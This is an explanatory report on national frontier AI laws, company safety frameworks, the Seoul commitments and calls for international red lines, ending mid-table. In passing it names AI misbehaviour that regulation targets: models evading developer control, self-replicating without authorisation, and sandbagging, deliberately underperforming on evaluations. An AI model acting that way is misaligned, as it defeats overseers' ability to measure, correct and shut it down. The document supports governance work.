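# National laws that turn AI developers' risk thresholds into legal duties, and whether they lead to international prohibitions or replace them

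## Voluntary thresholds, red lines and the first frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen or an AI system slipping out of human control. The European Union adopted the first in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed in 2025 and 2026. These laws build on safety policies that AI developers had been publishing voluntarily since 2023, in which each company names the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to handle as before. Over the same period, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have asked governments for an international agreement that prohibits certain AI systems and uses outright. Observers disagree on whether the laws prepare the ground for such an agreement or take its place.

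### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, whereas older AI systems did one job each. The models that meet this definition change as AI improves. That suits a policy statement but is awkward in a statute, because a company about to spend heavily on a new model cannot tell from the definition whether the law will apply.

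The US state laws therefore use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators that September. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips running without pause would take a little under four months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count also includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

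The reason to base thresholds on compute is that larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. An early draft of SB 53 comes close to giving an official reason. It would have let the state's Attorney General revise the definition of a covered developer. According to the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the Attorney General was to aim for a simple test that developers could apply before training and outsiders could verify. Compute meets these criteria fairly well, because a developer has to budget for its chips in advance, the measure is a single number, and an outsider who knows the hardware and the length of the run can estimate it.

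Compute is a cruder measure of danger. The drafters seem to have known this, because the same draft required the Attorney General to alert the legislature if poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, turned out to create substantial catastrophic risk. Legislators later removed the Attorney General's power over the definition, and a state department now recommends changes to it each year.

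### What a developer's safety policy contains

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. California's law calls such a document a frontier AI framework, meaning a developer's written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It usually covers which dangers the company watches for, how it tests its models for them, what safeguards it will apply and who in the company decides.

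Its central element is the capability threshold, a level of model ability, set in advance, at which the developer should add safeguards or decide not to proceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares setting one to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. Ability increases gradually, and a threshold fixes the point at which someone has to act.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background (the policy's example is an undergraduate science or engineering degree) to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, where the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models past this point Anthropic undertakes to maintain a set of protections:

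- classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model, with exemptions for trusted users;
- continual attempts to break those defences, by its own testers and by outsiders who earn a bounty for each hole they find;
- security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Anthropic can still sell a model that crosses the threshold, but under different conditions. Alongside its own plan, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and it declines to promise that it will follow its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what its competitors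 do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two risk levels, "High" and, above it, "Critical". It rules out deploying a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. Critical was a distant prospect when OpenAI wrote the first version of the framework. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached Critical in cybersecurity; it had rated earlier models no higher than High.

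These documents remain voluntary, and the companies keep them separate from their legal compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents, partly because its policy and the law use some of the same terms differently. In Anthropic's policy, "catastrophic risk" means threats on the scale of human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems. In SB 53, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident of a listed kind, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

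### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024 the practice spread from a few companies to most of the industry. On the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the official page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

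The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, committed each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company would explain how it chose its thresholds and check how close its models were to them. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below the thresholds. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

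That last promise is the closest the industry as a whole has come to accepting a duty to halt, but each company sets its own threshold, with government input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has breached it. Signatories can also change their approach later if they publicly explain why, and there is no penalty for breaking a promise. Another clause says that thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which a company's home government is party. No treaty set capability thresholds for AI models in 2024, so the clause left room for a future one.

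The people the British government quoted that day already expected the commitments to lead to different things. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the AI company xAI, thought they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Beth Barnes, who heads the model-testing organisation METR, called international agreement on red lines vital and welcomed the commitments as a move by many parties to set such lines. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw them as a step towards an international governance regime, but one that would obviously need other regulatory measures as well.

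Companies followed through unevenly. Twelve published frameworks after the summit, but *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave them low scores and found their commitments vague. It also pointed out that regulators in Europe and California had come to rely on the frameworks. Approaching legal deadlines led to some improvement. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued fuller versions, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The index still described the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because some of them lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

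### International red lines

In AI diplomacy, a red line is a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that applies regardless of the developer's own assessment. A capability threshold, by contrast, can trigger safeguards without prohibiting deployment. Anthropic's policy requires classifiers and tighter security for a model that could help a science graduate build a biological weapon, but the company may then sell access to it. A red line against AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction would bar anyone from deploying one.

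The best-known demand for such prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have since signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them operational, with robust enforcement.

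The organisers endorsed no particular list. Their examples fall into prohibited uses, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and prohibited behaviours, such as a system copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. Their timetable was more modest than the headline demand. By the end of 2026 they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement in which a group of willing states opened talks on a binding treaty. The treaty itself would come later and would contain a list of prohibitions, a means of verifying compliance and an independent body to oversee both.

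Under this plan, once states had agreed on the prohibitions, each would write them into domestic law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations. The organisers also saw company policies as compatible with the treaty. They wrote that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had begun to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice, and cited OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

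That example is weaker than it looks, because a company can revise its own threshold, which an international red line is meant to prevent. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy that contains the undertaking, after one of its models had come near the threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### The first laws, 2024 to 2026

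The European Union legislated first. Its AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models and adds further duties for models with systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details one way to fulfil these duties. Developers may follow the Code or show by other means that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

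California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would among other things have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and said that any workable framework had to keep pace with the technology. He also criticised the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

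Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to supply the missing evidence. Its report of June 2025 drew on empirical research, modelling and historical case studies, and recommended whistleblower protections and outside assessors, among other measures. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, aimed to put the report into law and focused on making developers disclose what they do about catastrophic risk. Amendments in the legislature narrowed it further, for instance by removing a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a week after the launch of the Global Call, and described it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.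 Wiener also signed the Global Call, so he evidently sees no conflict between it and his law.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026. Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315, in July 2026.

The Global Call's organisers wanted governments to agree on prohibitions and then write them into domestic law, but domestic law came first, and it mostly lets companies decide where the lines are. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines its thresholds and to comply with the framework it has published, but does not set any thresholds itself. Such laws may give governments the definitions, expertise and experience of enforcement that an international prohibition would need. They may also lead governments to think that they have already dealt with the problem.

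## What kind of line each law draws

SB 53 uses 10^26 operations and $500 million to determine which companies have duties, and 50 people and $1 billion to determine which disasters those companies must plan for. These thresholds are not limits, and under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer can exceed all four without owing a fine. The fines are for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with one's own framework.

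### Six kinds of line

A scope threshold determines who has duties under a law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while the threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore come under the EU's extra duties but not under SB 53. Even above California's threshold, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework only if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

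Crossing a scope threshold brings obligations, but it is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in the paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), argue that compute should be only an initial filter and never decide whether a model goes ahead. Compute is a rough guide to a model's abilities, which are a rough guide to the risk.

A harm threshold specifies how bad an event has to be to count under the law. SB 53 sets thresholds of 50 people killed or injured and $1 billion in property damage, each of which must result from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A hundred attacks that each injured ten people would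 not qualify. A crash in a company's share price would not qualify either, because the statute excludes lost equity value from property damage.

The statute specifies how severe the harm from such an event must be, but gives no probability for what counts as a "foreseeable and material risk" of one.

Capability thresholds, the levels of model ability set in company policies, are easier to test than risk. But the same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access and how well society has prepared. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many company frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their effects in the world. The level of risk a company will tolerate is then only implicit in its responses, such as restricting access or delaying a release.

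A risk threshold sets the tolerable level of risk directly, as a probability of a given harm. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from safely continuing its flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require operators whose risk falls between two such limits to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

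Koessler and her co-authors suggest that developers use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds. For example, suppose society will accept a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that someone carries out a biological attack of a certain size. Suppose also that 100 people a year try, each with a one in 10 million chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of an attack is then about one in 100,000, so a model available to all of them could multiply their chances by ten before the risk reached the limit. That tenfold increase would be the capability threshold. If safeguards kept the model from helping nine out of ten of the attackers, it could multiply the chances of the rest by about 90.

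The method's weakness is that it depends on how many people try each year, which nobody knows. If the number is 1,000 instead of 100, the risk is already at the limit before anyone releases a model. The paper therefore recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, with risk estimates as one input. It also warns that a risk threshold gives a company a motive to produce low estimates.

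An acceptance criterion is the rule that turns a measurement into a decision. Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can both serve as acceptance criteria, as can rules without thresholds, such as requiring the best available technology or the consent of the people at risk. Developers following the EU Code write their own criteria, which must meet the Code's requirements on risk tiers.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how AI developers increasingly judge marginal risk, the difference a new model makes compared with some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's. If a rule allows each model to be 20% riskier than the one before, five successive models could all pass, and the fifth could be about two and a half times as risky as the starting point.

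With a prohibition, the lawmaker rather than the developer decides that an activity is unacceptable, and writes any exceptions into the rule. Prohibitions can still be vague. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that pose an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophic harm, leaving somebody to decide which risks were unreasonable.

### Five questions and an invented example

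Five questions are enough to tell these lines apart in practice:

1. Who sets the line?
2. How precisely?
3. Who measures whether a model has crossed it?
4. What follows when a model does?
5. Who can change the line?

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds precise enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model exceeds them. Few of the phrases in company policies would meet that standard. For example, two competent testers could easily disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps someone.

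The answers depend on the legal form much more than on the subject. Take an invented rule that an AI model must not give a science graduate substantial help in making a biological weapon. It could take any of these forms:

- A voluntary promise: "We will not release a model that gives a science graduate substantial help in making a biological weapon."
- A duty to disclose: "Each developer shall publish how it decides whether a model gives a science graduate substantial help in making a biological weapon."
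- A duty to follow one's own policy: "Each developer shall publish a policy on models that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and shall comply with it."
- A regulator's standard: "No developer may release a model if, in a trial run by the agency, science graduates using it complete more than twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in exercise as graduates using only a search engine."
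- A treaty ban: "Each state shall prohibit anyone under its jurisdiction from developing or releasing a model that gives a science graduate substantial help in making a biological weapon."

| Form | Who sets the line | How precisely | Who measures | What follows when a model crosses it | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary promise | The developer | As it likes | The developer | Public criticism if it releases the model anyway | The developer, at any time |
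| Duty to disclose | The developer | As it likes, if it describes its method | The developer | Nothing, if its publications are complete and honest | The developer, if it publishes the change |
| Duty to follow own policy | The developer | As it likes | The developer; the state may check afterwards | Whatever the policy prescribes, with a penalty for ignoring it | The developer, subject to any notice the law requires |
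| Regulator's standard | The agency | To a number | The agency | Release is illegal | The agency, usually after consultation |
| Treaty ban | The member states | Often in general words, unless an annex defines a test | National authorities, perhaps with international inspectors | Each state punishes its own developers and answers to the others | The member states together |

Suppose a developer's own trial finds that graduates complete three times as many steps with its new model, and the company releases it. The release breaks the regulator's standard if the agency's trial gives the same result. Under the duty to disclose, the release is lawful as long as the company has honestly described how it makes such decisions.

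If the law requires a company to follow its own policy, whether the company is in breach depends on how the policy is worded. A company whose policy defines "substantial" as twice as many steps is in breach, while one whose policy leaves the matter to a safety committee's judgement probably is not. Companies with precise policies are therefore more likely to be penalised than those with vague ones, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for what the policy contains.

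The treaty ban is the hardest of the five to change, but its application to this case is unclear because states may disagree about whether three times as many steps is "substantial". A treaty would need something like the regulator's standard to settle such questions. This is one reason national rules could help an international prohibition even if they prohibit little themselves.

SB 53 combines the duty to disclose with the duty to follow one's own policy.

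### Rules that firms write for themselves

Regulators had used this combination in food plants, chemical works and mines long before anyone applied it to AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) named the approach and proposed a theory of when it should work. A regulator can intervene at three stages of a firm's activity. Technology-based rules prescribe what the firm does, such as which filter it installs. Performance-based rules limit the result, such as how much of a pollutant leaves the chimney. Management-based rules apply to planning. They require the firm to study the hazards it creates and write procedures to control them, and may also require it to follow those procedures.

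Critical limits in US food safety rules serve much the same purpose as capability thresholds in frontier AI frameworks. Since the late 1990s, meat and poultry processors have had to identify the hazards at each stage of production and the critical control points, where they can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point, the firm must set its own critical limit, monitor it, record the results and decide in advance what it will do if something exceeds the limit. The Department of Agriculture does not approve firms' safety plans in advance, but it can later find a plan inadequate.

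According to Coglianese and Lazer, the approach makes most sense when the government can neither easily measure the result nor prescribe one technique for everyone, because firms differ or technology changes quickly. Frontier AI meets both conditions fairly well. A regulator cannot count catastrophes that have not happened, and safeguards that suit this year's models may not work for next year's. Another common justification, that there are too many plans for officials to study each one before it takes effect, is weaker for frontier AI. The workplace rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites, while only a dozen or so companies have published frontier AI frameworks. An agency with enough experts could read every framework and send the poor ones back.

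Whether firms plan well and follow their plans depends on their incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer model in two stages. A firm first decides whether to spend *C* on planning. If it plans, it learns *M*, its net gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it brings in. The firm expects a penalty of *P*₁ if it does not plan, and *P*₂ if it plans and then does nothing. It then carries out the plan only if *M* > −*P*₂, meaning any loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty for ignoring it.

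If *M* is positive, a duty to plan is enough, because a firm that has to look for improvements will want to make the ones it finds. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this by requiring firms to make plans but not to carry them out. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had implemented at least some of the projects they had identified. If *M* is negative, the state has to enforce the plan as well, and this can discourage planning. For example, a study with a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million to the firm is worth up to $100,000. If the study also has a 10% chance of uncovering a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, its expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not doing it.

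Coglianese and Lazer think the hardest case is also the most common, the one in which firms have too little incentive either to plan or to follow through. Frontier AI seems to include a mixture of cases. Protecting a model's weights from thieves serves the company as well as the public, so *M* is probably positive for much of that work. Withholding a finished model is different because it can mean giving up profit. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework. If complying with the framework meant giving up $100 million in profit, avoiding a single fine would offset a hundredth of the loss, and less if the company thought it might escape detection. The rest of the incentive would have to come from its reputation, its customers or its own convictions.

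An older proposal gives the state a much larger role. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) proposes that the government compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or return them as too weak, and citizens' groups could comment. Breaking an approved rule would be punishable by law. The legislature would set minimum standards. Each company would pay for its own internal inspectors, and its compliance director would face criminal liability for failing to tell the agency when management overruled the inspectors.

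Braithwaite based the case for relying on insiders partly on interviews with more than 200 senior executives. At one Australian drug plant, the government sent one official for an announced one-day visit each year, while the parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week. A manager at a drug company could also slip under-strength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them, which a government inspector had no legal power to do. Insiders are better placed to find problems, but Braithwaite did not think this made companies more willing to fix them. The approval and reporting duties were meant to pressure companies to do so.

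Ian Ayres and Braithwaite developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They accept that agencies will rarely have the resources to catch and punish cheating often enough to make it unprofitable. Their answer combines public-interest groups that watch both the firm and the regulator, a business culture in which law-breaking is shameful, and sanctions that can escalate to the loss of a licence. SB 53 has some of these elements, since it requires companies to publish their frameworks and protects whistleblowers. But no agency approves the frameworks, no official has to report that management overruled the safety team, and there is no licence to revoke.

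### How such rules have worked elsewhere

Early compliance with the food safety rules was poor. Three years after the rules began to apply to fish processors, most processors still had plans that didn't meet the requirements. Inspectors came once a year, and on about half of their visits the product line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. In-depth reviews of 47 meat and poultry plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. These plants had government inspectors on site all the time, but the inspectors were trained to examine carcasses and mostly lacked the expertise to judge a plan.

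Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. The prevalence of *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report all these figures, caution that before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effects of other changes. The meat rules also came with government performance standards for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so firms did not choose all the limits they had to meet.

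A comparison group helps with the first difficulty. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, comparing those in the 14 US states that adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s with those in other states. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under the rules, and these plants were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

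Plants report their own releases, which complicates all research on the subject. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures.

Results for toxic chemicals may also be a poor guide to frontier AI. Toxic releases happen every year and can be weighed, and using fewer chemicals often saves money. A developer's success in preventing a catastrophe is much harder to observe, and its strongest safeguard, not releasing a model, may be very expensive. Chemical accidents are a closer match because they are rare, severe and hard to test for in advance. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but US regulators' first rule requiring hazard plans for accidents came in 1992, halfway through that period, so the rules may not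 explain all of the fall.

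## Acceptance criteria for systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The article does not specify how much risk may remain. Under the Code of Practice, the developer writes its own acceptance criteria for this remaining risk, applies them to each model and justifies the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

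### A voluntary code under a binding law

Article 55 binds every developer that puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, allows developers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A developer that meets one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators start from the assumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers.

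Article 55(2) reserves this presumption of conformity for standards, so CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was too generous in describing it as a strong incentive to sign the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had signatories recognise that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Code took eleven months to write. It came before the standards because, as interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains, standards take years and the duties were due to apply in August 2025.

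Signatories get a simpler relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Commission focuses on whether they adhere to the Code, and it promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they needed time to implement every measure. They can withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years and will invite them to sign any revised version.

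A developer that does not sign the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. It has to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives. The developer can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

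*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba and Moonshot, two of China's leading developers.

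Some of the 21 probably have no model covered by the safety chapter. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the final text, the experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that the Act's compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

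### From a list of risks to an estimate

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a frontier AI framework. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe and justify the acceptance criteria and outline the safeguards the company would need at each level of risk. In it, the company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions.

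In its Framework, a company must also disclose whether anyone outside it, including a government, influences the decision to proceed. A company may answer that nobody does. According to a note in the third draft, the developer did not need outside input or authorisation and only had to disclose whether it had any. The drafters took this idea from the Seoul commitments of 2024.

The company then identifies the systemic risks of its model. Appendix 1.4 specifies four that every signatory must consider:

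- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for people who want such weapons.
- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
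- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The first three resemble the kinds of incident in California's SB 53, but manipulation has no counterpart there. The Code has no equivalent of SB 53's harm thresholds.

Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to look beyond these four risks. They must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and determine which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories write scenarios of how the harm could occur.

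Measure 3.2 then requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected abilities and behaviour. The results depend a good deal on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed with better instructions, more computing time or access to a web browser. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it will have in use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

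Independent outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. If the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but it must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty. The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full process or on the market before the Code was published. The newer model's scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. This leaves much less room for risk to drift upward than a rule that lets each model be somewhat riskier than the last.

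Under Measure 3.3, the company does risk modelling, tracing the steps from the model to the harm. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm under Measure 3.4. The estimate may be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". If one company reported a moderate biological risk and another reported a 1% to 3% chance of €10 billion in damage (both examples are invented), an official could not tell which risk was larger.

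### Tiers and the safety margin

The company compares its findings with its systemic risk tiers, which represent increasing levels of risk. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks. For any other risk, the company may use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, although a company may add risk estimates or the model's behavioural tendencies. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had recommended a similar approach, and Anderljung was later one of the Code's vice-chairs. Measurability is the more demanding condition, because a phrase such as "significant help" meets it only if the company also specifies a test and a result.

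At least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. If a company has three cyber tiers and its new model reaches the third, it must define a fourth, because otherwise it couldn't register that a later model was more dangerous.

The company has to explain in its Framework how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the model as a whole, is acceptable. Reaching a tier does not by itself make the risk unacceptable. For example, the company might accept a model in the third tier if filters block dangerous requests and the weights are well protected.

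Before deciding whether the systemic risk is acceptable, the company must add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users get around the safeguards.

An invented example shows how much the margin can matter. A company's Framework puts a model in the third cyber tier if it completes at least 60 of 100 simulated break-ins without human help. The new model completes 46. After the company released its last three models, outside users found better tools and instructions that raised those models' scores on the same test by 5, 9 and 16 points, an average of 10. With only 100 tasks, the new model's score could also easily be about 10 points too high or too low by chance.

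| What the company adds to the score | Adjusted score | In the third tier? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46 | No |
| The average past gain (10) | 56 | No |
| The largest past gain (16) | 62 | Yes |
| The average past gain and the statistical error (10 + 10) | 66 | Yes |

The company would have trouble defending the first row, because Measure 4.1 lists under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties to consider. The choice between the other rows is harder to police, because the Code requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no number or formula. A company that uses the average gain instead of the largest can therefore keep its model out of the third tier without falsifying anything.

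If the company uses the largest gain, it must treat the model as having reached the tier, even though no test has shown this. It then needs the safeguards that its Framework requires for that tier, and under Measure 4.2 it may proceed only after determining that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The Model Report

The company explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders' views or test results influenced the decision.

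A company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The company in the example might write that its reasoning fails if anyone gets the model to complete 55 break-ins. If that happened, it would have to update the report, and it could hardly dismiss the result as unimportant after naming it in advance. Even without such a result, it must send an update on each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

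Developers also send the AI Office the evidence behind their justification. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can ask for more, and can use the samples to check whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because of a software fault, which scores alone would not show.

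The AI Office does not approve the model, though. The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, but a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim report by then and the full version up to 15 business days later. The Code also does not require prior approval of company rules, which Braithwaite proposed. A company sends its Framework to the AI Office within five business days of signing off on it, and can go ahead without waiting for a reply.

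The public gets much less information. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove commercially sensitive details. CSET criticised this because it leaves outsiders little basis for judging a company's safety practices.

### What changed after the third draft

The AI Office chose independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the Code. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The second draft appeared in December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May for the final text, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July.

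The second draft required companies to define tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The third dropped this because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. The section on acceptance criteria changed again between the third draft and the final text:

| | Third draft | Final text |
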